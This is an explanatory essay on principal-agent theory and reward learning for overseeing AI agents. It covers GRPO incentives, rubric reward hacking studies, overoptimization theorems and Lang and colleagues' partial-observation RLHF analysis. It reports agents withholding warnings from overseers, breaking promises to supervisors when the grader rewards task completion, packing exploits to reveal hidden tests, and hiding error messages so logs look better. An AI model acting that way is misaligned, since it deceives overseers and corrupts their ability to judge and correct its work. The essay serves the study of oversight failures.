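In Tong's oversight game of July 2026, asking carries a penalty, and an AI that shares the human's goal may let a harmful action go ahead because a warning would have no effect. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors detect whether the shelf is sound, which the operator cannot see from the floor. Fetching the item is worth 430 to the operator on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is broken.

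The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the shelf is broken, so she expects the action to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. The robot has found that the shelf is broken. It can ask her to review the action, but this lowers the payoff to them both by 100. If she treats the request as routine, she will still put the chance at 30 percent and let the robot go ahead. Asking would then lower the payoff without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking and will probably bring down the stack.

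If both understood that the robot asks only when the shelf is broken, she would learn from the question that it was broken, and she would stop the robot. The robot is not sure that she minds accidents enough to stop it, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that she does is above 100/840, or about 12 percent. Her estimate of the danger no longer affects whether the robot should ask. If she instead treats questions as routine, she stops the robot only when her estimate is above 430/1,270, or about 34 percent, and it is just below that.

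The failure may correct itself over time. After seeing a stack fall, the operator will be more suspicious of the next proposal. The robot could also ask a question now that it expects her to ignore, so that she takes its next one seriously. Tong shows that always asking about a broken shelf can be better than never asking if the later benefits are large enough, but does not work out the best policy over many rounds.

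Tong describes the same problem for a coding agent that finds a hidden fault in a login system but works for an executive who cannot read code. Tong suggests making the agent's questions credible, for example by keeping them rare. If the agent asked for approval at every step, its warning about yen payments would look like all its other requests.

### Telling the explanations apart

An engineer who discovers that the agent read the yen warning and left it out of its report therefore can't infer that the agent meant to mislead her. The agent may have stood to gain from her approval, but it may also have treated the warning as clutter, had no reason to expect it to change her decision, or failed to connect it with its own repair. A single run would look much the same in all these cases. But these explanations predict different responses to changes in the agent's situation, which a developer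 could test over many runs.

The most direct test for a conflict of interests is to vary whether a fact reflects badly on the agent while keeping it equally useful to the engineer. In one set of runs, the comment about yen would show that the agent's repair was incomplete. In another, it would show an equally serious fault in code the agent had not been asked to touch. An agent that reports the second fault but omits the first is behaving like the contractor who hides low scores, because an assistant that was only trying to save the engineer time would treat the two faults alike.

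Other tests change one condition that an explanation depends on:

| Possible reason for withholding | Change that should reduce it |
|---|---|
| The agent gains if the overseer overrates its work | The overseer knows which relevant facts the agent has seen |
| An unusual choice would make the agent look less able | The overseer judges results and does not see the choice |
| The agent has no better way to point the overseer to what matters | The agent can add a short explanation that she will read |
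| The overseer would ignore a warning | Every warning leads to a review, and the agent has evidence of this |
| The agent missed the fact or its importance | None of the above |

The overseer's decisions provide further evidence. If she decides better when she receives the missing fact, the omission did not help her. If the full record makes her decisions worse, as the full list of versions did, the agent may have been right to shorten it. Better decisions would not prove a conflict, though, since Tong's operator would also have decided better with the fact the robot withheld.

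Some changes can increase disclosure for more than one reason. Guaranteeing that reports are reviewed would help an agent whose warnings had gone unread, but it might also make a strategic agent disclose more if the reviewer was likely to find the fault anyway. A developer would therefore need to combine the tests to work out why an agent withholds information, and training the agent to admit failures could change the results again. If an agent kept omitting only the facts that counted against it, even when reporting took no effort and the overseer acted on every warning, its behavior would be hard to explain without some conflict between what its training rewarded and what the overseer wanted.

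## Which contract results hold for trained agents

Contract theory describes people who want money, dislike risk and can turn a job down. A language model in training earns no wage and isn't given the choice to decline. Some theorems about pay depend on features of employment that training lacks, but most results on distortion require only that the reward omit part of what the overseer wants.

### From wages to training rewards

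Suppose a developer trains a coding model on the payment job with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The model makes several attempts, say eight, and software gives each one a reward R, such as the share of tests it passes. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage,

A = (R − m) / s,

where m is the average reward of the eight attempts and s is their standard deviation. It then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

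When a model is trained, the reward takes the place of the wage, and training updates take the place of the agent's choice. An employee reads his contract and works out which actions will pay. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a model can learn to score highly without reasoning about the reward at all. A measure can therefore affect a model's behavior even if it is kept secret from the model. For example, a log can't motivate a programmer who hasn't been told about it, but a reward computed from that log would change a model over many updates.

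| In a contract | In training | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay depends on a measure | Reward depends on a measure | Yes |
| The agent chooses, knowing the terms | Updates favour whatever scored well | Often the same result by another route |
| Effort costs the agent something | Steps, context and output length are limited | Partly, since the limits may be loose |
| Strength of the incentive | Length of training, and any penalty for moving away from the starting model | Partly |
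| The agent can refuse the job | No counterpart | No |
| The agent wants extra pay for risk | No counterpart | No |

For trained agents, limited computation and attention take the place of the costly effort in contract theory. If the model may take only fifty steps, a yen test uses steps it could have spent on something else. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, list the finite context window as a source of private information, because a supervising model does not automatically see what another agent has read. The same window limits how much the agent can attend to. But when these limits are loose, a model can do more graded work without doing less ungraded work.

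The strength of the incentive is harder to translate. GRPO divides R − m by s, and doubling every reward doubles both, so the advantages stay the same. The developer therefore can't weaken the incentive by scaling down the rewards. She can instead stop training earlier or subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty. A short or heavily penalized training run is therefore the closest equivalent to a weak incentive.

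Risk hardly matters for trained agents, because these algorithms optimize for average reward. Random scoring errors cancel over enough attempts, so they slow training but require no compensation. With risk aversion r at zero, the best surplus in the one-task model is 0.5 however noisy the signal, and a second signal of the same effort only speeds up learning. In the formula for the teacher's pay, the denominator becomes 1 but the numerator is unchanged. Noise is therefore no longer a reason to reward measured work weakly, but the displacement of other work still is. Trained agents have no right to refuse, but this does not affect the slopes, because that right only determined the agent's fixed payment in these models.

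Baker's result holds best for trained agents because it does not depend on risk aversion. If no test covers the fault during training, careful and careless attempts earn the same reward. The advantages for all eight attempts are then zero, so the update does not train the model to be careful.

The model differs from Baker's programmer, who neglects untested code because care takes effort. The model keeps whatever habits it had, unless care uses up steps it needs for graded work or training on other tasks changes those habits. Care learned on tested code may even spread to untested code if the model does not distinguish the two. Baker's agent always knows which circumstance he is in, so Baker's result should describe a model better as it becomes better at telling what the reward covers.

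*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) tested the contract arithmetic directly. Over 3,000 rounds with a language-model agent, a principal tried 21 shares of the reward and settled close to the share calculated from theory. However, the researchers had already trained the agent to respond optimally to contracts, so the experiment provides little evidence about how closely ordinary training resembles a contract.

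### Objections to the comparison

The economist Robin Hanson argued that principal-agent research counts against a scenario in which AI systems gain great influence at human expense, because its models rarely predict that agents extract so much from their principals. Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, concluded that this research provides little evidence either way. Several of their reasons also apply to training.

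Economists rarely study a principal who is less capable than her agent, and Carlier and Davidson found only two papers that did. This matters most for results about the best contract. Baker's principal knows how often each circumstance occurs and uses that to calculate the slope. A developer who can't do the calculation will usually pick a worse reward, but the agent will still move toward whatever she measures. Her losses will therefore be at least as large as those under the best contract.

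Contract models have been called brittle because small changes in their assumptions can completely change the best contract. In one example, a contractor abandons all unmeasured work for a bonus of 0.01. The models' predictions about the direction of an effect are therefore safer to rely on than their predictions about its size.

Most contract models assume that someone will enforce the terms. In training, the developer's own software applies the reward, so she doesn't need a court to enforce it, but the agent must not interfere with the scoring. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. Carlier and Davidson expected people to stop using AI systems that they could not hold to a contract, but that would protect only those who noticed the problem.

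Two further objections are weaker. The first is that AI systems do not work for wages, but a training reward can work even if the agent does not want it. The second is that economists measure only the agent's gain on the delegated task, which leaves out anything the agent later does with influence it has acquired. That omission is serious in a forecast of AI risk, but less so in a theory of how to judge a piece of work.

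The most damaging objection for an overseer is that these models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it is easy to write a model in which the principal rewards an outcome without realizing that a harmful action also produces it. Economists have paid such models little attention because the harm follows so directly. The engineer could not learn from a formula for the best reward that yen payments take a separate route.

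*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from this ignorance. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody writes one, because people cannot foresee every situation and some things cost too much to write down or verify. Rewards for AI have gaps for similar reasons, so the paper calls misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" and advises designers to plan for them. For example, it is easier to reward a self-driving car for speed than for making room for other drivers. Designers may therefore need to reward speed less than they could, so that the car still makes room.

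Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system's interests conflict with its designer's as soon as its reward differs from what she wants, even though she chose its goal. They call a system weakly strategic if it scores well on its own reward at her expense, and strongly strategic if it might also resist changes to that reward. The results on distortion hold even if the system is only weakly strategic.

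"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" identifies one large difference between people and machines. A mover whose contract pays only for moving boxes still walks around a vase in her path, because law, custom and her conscience add terms that the contract omits. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Language models have since learned many such norms from human text, which narrows this difference, but an agent can still break a norm it has learned if training rewards something else.

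Ownership, the economists' remedy for unmeasured damage, works poorly for trained agents. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield liken it to giving an AI the full return from its work. For example, a photo-tagging system might earn reward for the network's size, advertising revenue and publicity as well as for correct tags. This broader measure should help, but a model in training still responds only to losses that somebody has included in the reward, whereas a human owner also bears losses that nobody measured in advance.

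### When more optimization destroys value

A reward that omits some of what a person values can still be useful for a while. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows when optimizing such a reward further must eventually do harm. In the paper's model, a person values L features of the world, but the reward covers only J of them. More of any feature is better, but all of them draw on shared resources. The AI raises its reward step by step until it can raise it no further, or without limit if nothing stops it.

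In their example, a website ranks posts. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, and that each pair stays equal as the ranking changes:

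| | Start | Midway | Later | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue plus engagement (rewarded) | 2 | 10 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Diversity plus well-being (unrewarded) | 14 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total value | 16 | 20 | 16 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first, because the site began with too little revenue and engagement. Further optimization erases those gains and then leaves the designer worse off than at the start, even though the reward rises throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every unrewarded feature ends at its lowest possible value.

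Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the features can go and how much their loss matters. Suppose two features have amounts x and y, x + y can be at most 0, and the reward covers only x. If total value is x + y, the AI can keep raising x and lowering y by the same amount without doing harm. If total value is instead −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, each feature matters more the lower it gets. Total value then falls from −2 at x = y = 0 to about −20 at x = 3 and y = −3, and to about −148 at x = 5 and y = −5.

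Their main theorem covers both cases. It concerns the set of feasible states whose value is at least some chosen level. If this set is closed and bounded for every level, however low, as in the second case, then moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or brings the value below that level. Optimizing any incomplete reward then ends below the chosen level, provided that an unrewarded feature can fall far enough. It is also necessary that the set be closed and bounded for every level, and this fails in the first case because the set is unbounded.

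The theorem concerns optimization that continues to the end, and training usually stops well before that. In the ranking example, a developer who stopped midway would get the best possible result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about capability. In its model, an AI that perfectly maximizes a fixed reward based on outcomes is likely to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what she wants. Limiting the AI's capability by the right amount avoids this and still produces valuable results. Finding the right point is the hard part in practice, because the reward never falls, even past that point.

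Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The first is to have the AI leave the unrewarded features as they were, so that any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain. In the ranking example, though, the resources are fully used at the start, so this rule would also prevent the improvement from 16 to 20. The second is for the designer to revise the reward at regular intervals, for example by adding diversity once it has fallen, but she can do this only if she can see that it has fallen.

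### Why uncovered qualities get too little effort

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) ask how an agent divides limited effort at a given moment. Their first four axioms are that good work has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that the agent's resources are finite. The fifth, that tools used together create new qualities to check, matters only for their claim about tools.

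Let wᵢ be the true value of one unit of quality i, and gᵢ(eᵢ) the amount of it that effort eᵢ produces, with diminishing returns. The ideal division of effort maximizes the sum of wᵢgᵢ(eᵢ). The agent instead behaves as if it were maximizing the sum of vᵢgᵢ(eᵢ), where

vᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers quality i, and

vᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Here rᵢ is the weight of quality i in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the principal's own goals, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang call the ratio Dᵢ = vᵢ/wᵢ the distortion index. It is 1 − λ for every uncovered quality and higher for every covered one.

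The central result is that uncovered qualities get less effort than they should. The proof assumes that every quality gets some effort under both the ideal division and the agent's. At the ideal, one more unit of effort is worth the same wherever it goes, so wᵢgᵢ′ equals some number m for every quality. For the agent, vᵢgᵢ′ equals some number n. Dividing one equation by the other shows that the agent's gᵢ′ is n/(mDᵢ) times the ideal one. Because returns diminish, a quality gets too little effort exactly when Dᵢ is below n/m. If Dᵢ were at least n/m for the uncovered qualities, it would be above n/m for every covered one. The agent would then put more effort than the ideal into every covered quality and no less into the others, which would exceed the total effort available. So Dᵢ is below n/m for the uncovered qualities, and each gets too little effort.

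The paper's further claims are less reliable. According to one corollary, a covered quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. The correct threshold is n/m, which can be well below 1. For example, suppose two qualities each have a true weight of 1, and effort e produces 2√e of either. The reward covers only the first, with a weight of 0.8, and λ is 0.5, so the indexes are 0.9 and 0.5. Effort is proportional to v², so the first quality gets 0.81/(0.81 + 0.25), or 76 percent, of the effort, when the ideal is 50 percent. Its index is below 1 but above n/m, which is 0.73 here. A developer who trusted the corollary would raise the reward for the first quality and draw even more effort away from the second.

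The corollary also includes the claim that a quality with a higher index gets more effort. This fails if the true weights differ, because an agent may put more effort into an uncovered quality worth four times as much as a covered one.

Nor does the theorem say how much the distortion costs. With this production function, the share of the ideal value that the principal receives is

Σwᵢvᵢ / √(Σwᵢ² · Σvᵢ²),

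which is the square root of Baker's fraction, with sums in place of averages. In the example it is 96 percent, so a large shift in effort loses only 4 percent of the value. If λ were 0.9, the loss would be 21 percent.

The paper's claim about tools counts the qualities to be checked without weighing them by importance, and the same formula shows how much that matters. An agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities to check, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than T², the share of qualities that it covers falls toward zero, and Wang and Huang conclude that distortion grows without bound. If 100 tools all interact, for example, there are 5,050 qualities, and an evaluation that checks only whether each tool works by itself covers 2 percent of them. With λ close to 1, the principal gets about 14 percent of the ideal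 value if all the qualities matter equally, but 99.8 percent if each interaction matters only a hundredth as much as a tool.

Wang and Huang expect the objection that one overall score could cover all the interactions, and reply that a single number carries only one dimension of information. But in their own model, a single score that gave every quality its true weight would produce the ideal division of effort. The number of separate scores matters less than whether their total rises when the work improves. Their proposed test, which gives the same model different numbers of tools and measures the quality of what nobody grades, is still a good one.

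Measuring λ would be harder. Wang and Huang suggest comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, which suits an employee who works less hard when unobserved. But if training has made a model long-winded, it will stay that way whether or not it is being evaluated, so the comparison could wrongly suggest that the evaluation had no influence.

### Graded and ungraded quality in trained models

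A finished model can do worse on ungraded qualities for many reasons. To show that training caused the gap, researchers have to compare the model before and after training, or compare models trained on different rewards.

A study by METR, which evaluates AI models, shows only that a gap exists between agents' test scores and how often maintainers approve their code. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes by AI agents, without telling them who had written the code. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the changes in the main analysis had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68 percent. After adjusting for this strictness,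 METR found that approval rates for the agents' changes were about 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

These agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, though human contributors usually can. The benchmark's tests also may not resemble the rewards the developers used in training. The main advance from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, which those tests do not measure, so higher test scores need not mean lower code quality.

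Stronger evidence comes from training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging the answer to a particular prompt. A judge model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model this way on medical questions and compared it with the original. A panel of three leading models preferred the trained model on 86 percent of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78 percent when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

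The training judge agreed with the panel on about 92 percent of criteria, so its errors probably do not explain most of this. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9 percent depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. That fits the multitask model well. But Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version of the training only once and did not vary this balance, so they call their evidence for this explanation correlational.

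*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to isolating a cause. Its experiments trained another small model on medical rubrics, with three repetitions. Scores on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while scores on physician-written criteria, which the training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained answers were four times as long, but cutting them by 42 percent hardly helped. Training the model to imitate good answers from the same collection, without a reward, raised its score on the physicians' criteria. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens the incentive, but it restored that score only when the model had stopped learning.

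Changing how the rubric combined its criteria did help. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to an easy criterion, such as a reminder to drink water, and a hard one, such as sending the patient to the right kind of care. The model meets the easy one 50 percent of the time and the hard one 20 percent of the time. With a simple sum, raising either chance by 40 points adds 0.2 to the average reward, so the reward favors neither. If the model earns the reward only by meeting both, and the two chances are independent, the same 40-point increase adds 0.08 for the easy criterion and 0.2 for the hard one. Grouping the original criteria this way, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria.

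The paper also measured something close to P in Baker's model, which is the effect of effort on the measure. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Mentioning a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. From these figures, one could have predicted that training would encourage mentioning specific items without analysis much more than including the most important advice.

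Rubric training does not cause this harm everywhere. When two judge models compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine but almost always preferred the trained one in creative and other writing. In *Autorubric* (2026), 50 steps of training on instruction-following rubrics improved style and formatting most, but performance on a separate test still held steady or rose for eight of nine types of instruction. The harm may occur only with longer training, or with rubrics that omit something that competes directly with what they reward.

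A quality can also decline when the reward gives it little weight. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that a chat model's total rubric score rose while its score on conciseness criteria steadily fell. They then gave each broad aspect of quality equal weight. The total score rose just as fast, conciseness held up better, and the average result on a separate chat benchmark late in training was 72.5 instead of 67.4. Because only the treatment of the rubric changed, this is good evidence that its balance caused part of the decline. The untrained model had scored 61.8 on the benchmark, so training with the unbalanced reward still improved the result.

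Hiding part of the rubric also helps, though for a different reason than economists would give. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first reproduced the rise and fall in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. On medical questions, a stronger judge's score peaked after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. Since both judges applied the same criteria, the gap came from the training judge's mistakes rather than from missing criteria. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the later decline. On science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4 with half the criteria left out and 50.4 with the full rubric.

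In Ederer and colleagues' model, uncertain weights work because the agent dislikes risk. Randomly leaving out criteria barely changes the average direction of training. Yang and colleagues suggest that these omissions add the most noise to answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion, which makes narrow tricks harder to learn. They regard this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

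### When the model anticipates its grader

In all these experiments, updates could have shaped the model's habits without the model representing the reward. Højmark and colleagues tested whether behaviour also depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. They used saved versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint further, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing tasks. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

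| | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint broke its promise | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint broke its promise | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint might have absorbed new documents more readily. To check this, Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests on harmless choices of coding style. The tendency to side with the grader over users or leadership generally grew during training, but the results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and leadership.

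The change therefore happened during the training run, but without a parallel run on different rewards, the comparison cannot show which part of the training caused it. A second comparison narrows down the cause. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The results apply to coding tasks, and safety training might change them.

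Which parts of contract theory are relevant depends on whether a model acts out of habit or in expectation of reward. A model that only follows habits learned from past rewards will behave the same whether or not it expects anyone to check. The late o3 checkpoint was more like Holmstrom's agent, who acts on what he expects the principal to reward. Telling such a model that a log will count toward its reward could change its conduct at once, but so could evidence that nobody reads the log.

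## What reward learning infers from partial observations

In contract theory, the principal decides what to reward, but a developer who uses RLHF has to infer it from human comparisons. If the evaluators see only part of each run, she learns how good the runs look to them. Lang and colleagues worked out how an agent behaves when it maximizes how good its runs look to the evaluators. They also asked how much of the true reward a developer could recover if she knew what the evaluators believed about the parts they did not see.

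### How good a run looks

Let s now stand for the full sequence of states in a run. Its return G(s) is the sum of the rewards that the evaluator would give to those states if she could see them all. She sees only an observation o = O(s), such as a log. Her belief B(s | o) is the probability she gives to run s after seeing o. Lang and colleagues allow any belief, sensible or not, whose probabilities add up to 1.

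To her, an observation is worth the average return of the runs that might lie behind it:

(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s).

When she compares two observations, she prefers the first with probability

σ(β · [(B·G)(o₁) − (B·G)(o₂)]),

where σ is the same function as in the reward model, and β measures how consistently she picks the one she thinks is better.

Standard RLHF fits a formula of this kind but treats her answer as a comparison of the runs themselves. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns

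G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)),

up to a constant that makes no difference to training. Two runs with the same log get the same score, whatever happened in them. If we average G over the runs that a policy π produces, we get its true return J(π). If we average G_obs instead, we get its apparent return J_obs(π), and this is what training maximizes. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same target and so the same problem.

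### Why something has to give

A run's overestimation error E⁺(s) is the amount by which G_obs(s) exceeds G(s), and its underestimation error E⁻(s) is the amount by which G(s) exceeds G_obs(s). Each error is zero when there is no such excess. A policy's errors E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over its runs.

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

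- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher apparent return.
- It shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error and also a lower true return.

Overjustification can look like good behaviour because it makes the evaluator's estimates more accurate, but it takes effort away from the task itself. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser explaining last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next week's.

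Their main theorem compares a policy π_obs, which maximizes the apparent return but not the true return, with a policy π*, which maximizes the true return but not the apparent return. Relative to π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof takes a few lines. At most one of the two errors can be above zero in any run, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy's runs gives

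E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Going from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right side grows. The left side must grow too, so E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. Deceptive inflation is a rise in E⁺ together with the higher apparent return, and overjustification is a fall in E⁻ together with the lower true return.

The same equation sets a minimum size for the error. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a requirement that the gap between apparent and true return must grow by at least as much as the true return falls. If a policy's true return is 2 units lower than the best policy's, its gap must be at least 2 units larger.

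An auditor who finds that people overrate an agent's work has not yet shown that training chose the wrong policy. Lang and colleagues give an example in which the best policy looks better than it is, and another in which a policy looks worse than it is and still isn't the best. The definition of deceptive inflation also doesn't require intent, so an agent could meet it through habit alone.

### Hiding an error message

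In Lang and colleagues' first example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA. Working drivers are worth 1 to the user, and working CUDA is worth another 10. An attempt to install CUDA succeeds with probability p. A failed attempt is worth −5, or −(5 + r) if the agent suppressed the error message, where r is how much the user minds the hiding itself.

Once the drivers work, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with ordinary logging, or try with error messages switched off. A success shows up in the log either way. If the log reports the drivers and nothing else, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the failure. Let h be the probability that the evaluator gives to the second explanation, which we can call her suspicion. She values such a log at

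(1 − h) · 1 + h · (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

A log that shows the failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4 to her. Hiding errors therefore looks better than logging them when 1 − h(5 + r) is above −4, which means

h < 5/(5 + r).

The chance of success does not affect this threshold. If r is 1, the agent learns to hide errors unless the evaluator is more than 83 percent sure that a silent log conceals a failure. If r is 5, the threshold is 50 percent. If r is 0, meaning the evaluator minds a hidden failure no more than an open one, any doubt that a silent log conceals a failure makes hiding look better.

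The table gives the returns for r = 1.

| Chance of success | Policy | True return | Apparent return, 50% suspicion | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try, and log errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| 50% | Try, and hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop after the drivers | **1** | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try, and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
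| 10% | Try, and hide errors | −3.4 | **−0.7** | −2.9 |

When the chance of success is 50 percent, the agent should attempt the task and log any errors. An evaluator with 50 percent suspicion will instead train it to hide them. This is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates the agent's reward by 1.5 on average, compared with zero when the agent logs errors honestly. At 90 percent suspicion, training produces the honest policy.

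Making evaluators more suspicious doesn't always help, as the lower half of the table shows. There the attempt has only a 10 percent chance of success, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. The moderately suspicious evaluator again trains it to hide errors. The very suspicious one trains it to make the attempt with full logging, even though it will probably fail, because a silent log would make her suspect something worse. This second failure is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues show that whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the right policy. Trying and hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because a failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success leaves a better one.

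### Paying to be believed

The second example reverses the logging. The agent installs Python and may then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if its installation fails. The agent can also switch on verbose logging, which confirms a success but produces a long log that the user would rather not read. Suppose that working NumPy adds 5 to the reward, a failed attempt subtracts 1, the long log subtracts r = 1, and the chance of success is 50 percent.

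Leaving out the value of Python, which is the same in every case, default logging has a true return of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. Verbose logging has a return of 1.5, and skipping NumPy has a return of 0. But suppose that the evaluator, on seeing a log that does not mention NumPy, thinks it is installed with probability t. Then the three policies look like this to her:

| Policy | True return | Apparent return | At 90% trust | At 10% trust |
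|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default logging | **2** | 2.5t − 0.5 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 5t | **4.5** | 0.5 |

If her trust is above 30 percent, the agent learns to skip the installation and let her assume that it worked. Below 30 percent, it learns to produce the long log, giving up 1 unit of value after each success to prove that NumPy is there. It never learns the best policy, because she can see that policy's failures but can't tell its successes from skipping the installation.

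A policy can meet the formal definition of overjustification without explaining anything. In the trusting case, skipping NumPy is deceptive inflation, but it also counts as overjustification because it removes the small underestimate that came with default logging and has a lower true return.

The evaluator can't always avoid these problems by answering differently. Lang and colleagues construct a case where no set of answers leads to the best policy, and the payment job can be adapted to match it. Suppose that repairing both routes visibly breaks the program in 5 percent of runs, while repairing only the main route never does. The engineer sees either a pass or a broken program, and no scores for those two outcomes make the complete repair the agent's single best choice. If RLHF learns a higher score for a pass, the partial repair scores higher on average because it always passes. If it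 learns a higher score for a broken program, the agent does best by breaking the program.

### What a developer recovers by knowing the beliefs

These examples go wrong partly because the learning algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Suppose instead that the developer knows B exactly and fits the formula that actually describes the evaluator's choices. The developer can then infer every difference in (B·G) between observations from her choices, and the remaining question is whether these differences determine G.

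Two sets of return functions settle it. The first, ker B, contains every function whose average under the evaluator's belief is zero for every observation. Adding one of these to G would not change a single answer she gives. The second, im Γ, contains every return function that is a sum of rewards for individual states. (Γ is the map that adds the rewards up.) Lang and colleagues prove that a return function fits all the feedback if and only if it has the form

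G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both sets, written ker B ∩ im Γ. They call this intersection the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the developer recovers the true return up to a constant, which is all that training needs.

In the NumPy example, there is no ambiguity. Comparisons of other runs give us the value of stopping after Python, which we have set at 0. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a silent log means NumPy is working, and values that log at 0.5, then a working NumPy must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5.

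In the CUDA example, however, the feedback leaves the reward ambiguous, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, the developer can infer only that the two kinds of success have an average value of 10. The true value of each is 10, but values of 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with error messages switched off would fit the feedback equally well. With the second pair of values and a 50 percent chance of success, hiding errors would have a return of 8 and normal logging −1.5, so the agent would learn to hide errors even though the developer had modelled the evaluator perfectly.

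Lang and colleagues tested both methods in simulation, with r = 1:

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Standard RLHF learned to | With beliefs modelled, it learned to | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% suspicion | Hide errors | Hide errors | Try, and log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% suspicion | Try, and log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% trust | Skip NumPy | Use default logging | Use default logging |
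| NumPy | 50% | 10% trust | Use verbose logging | Use default logging | Use default logging |

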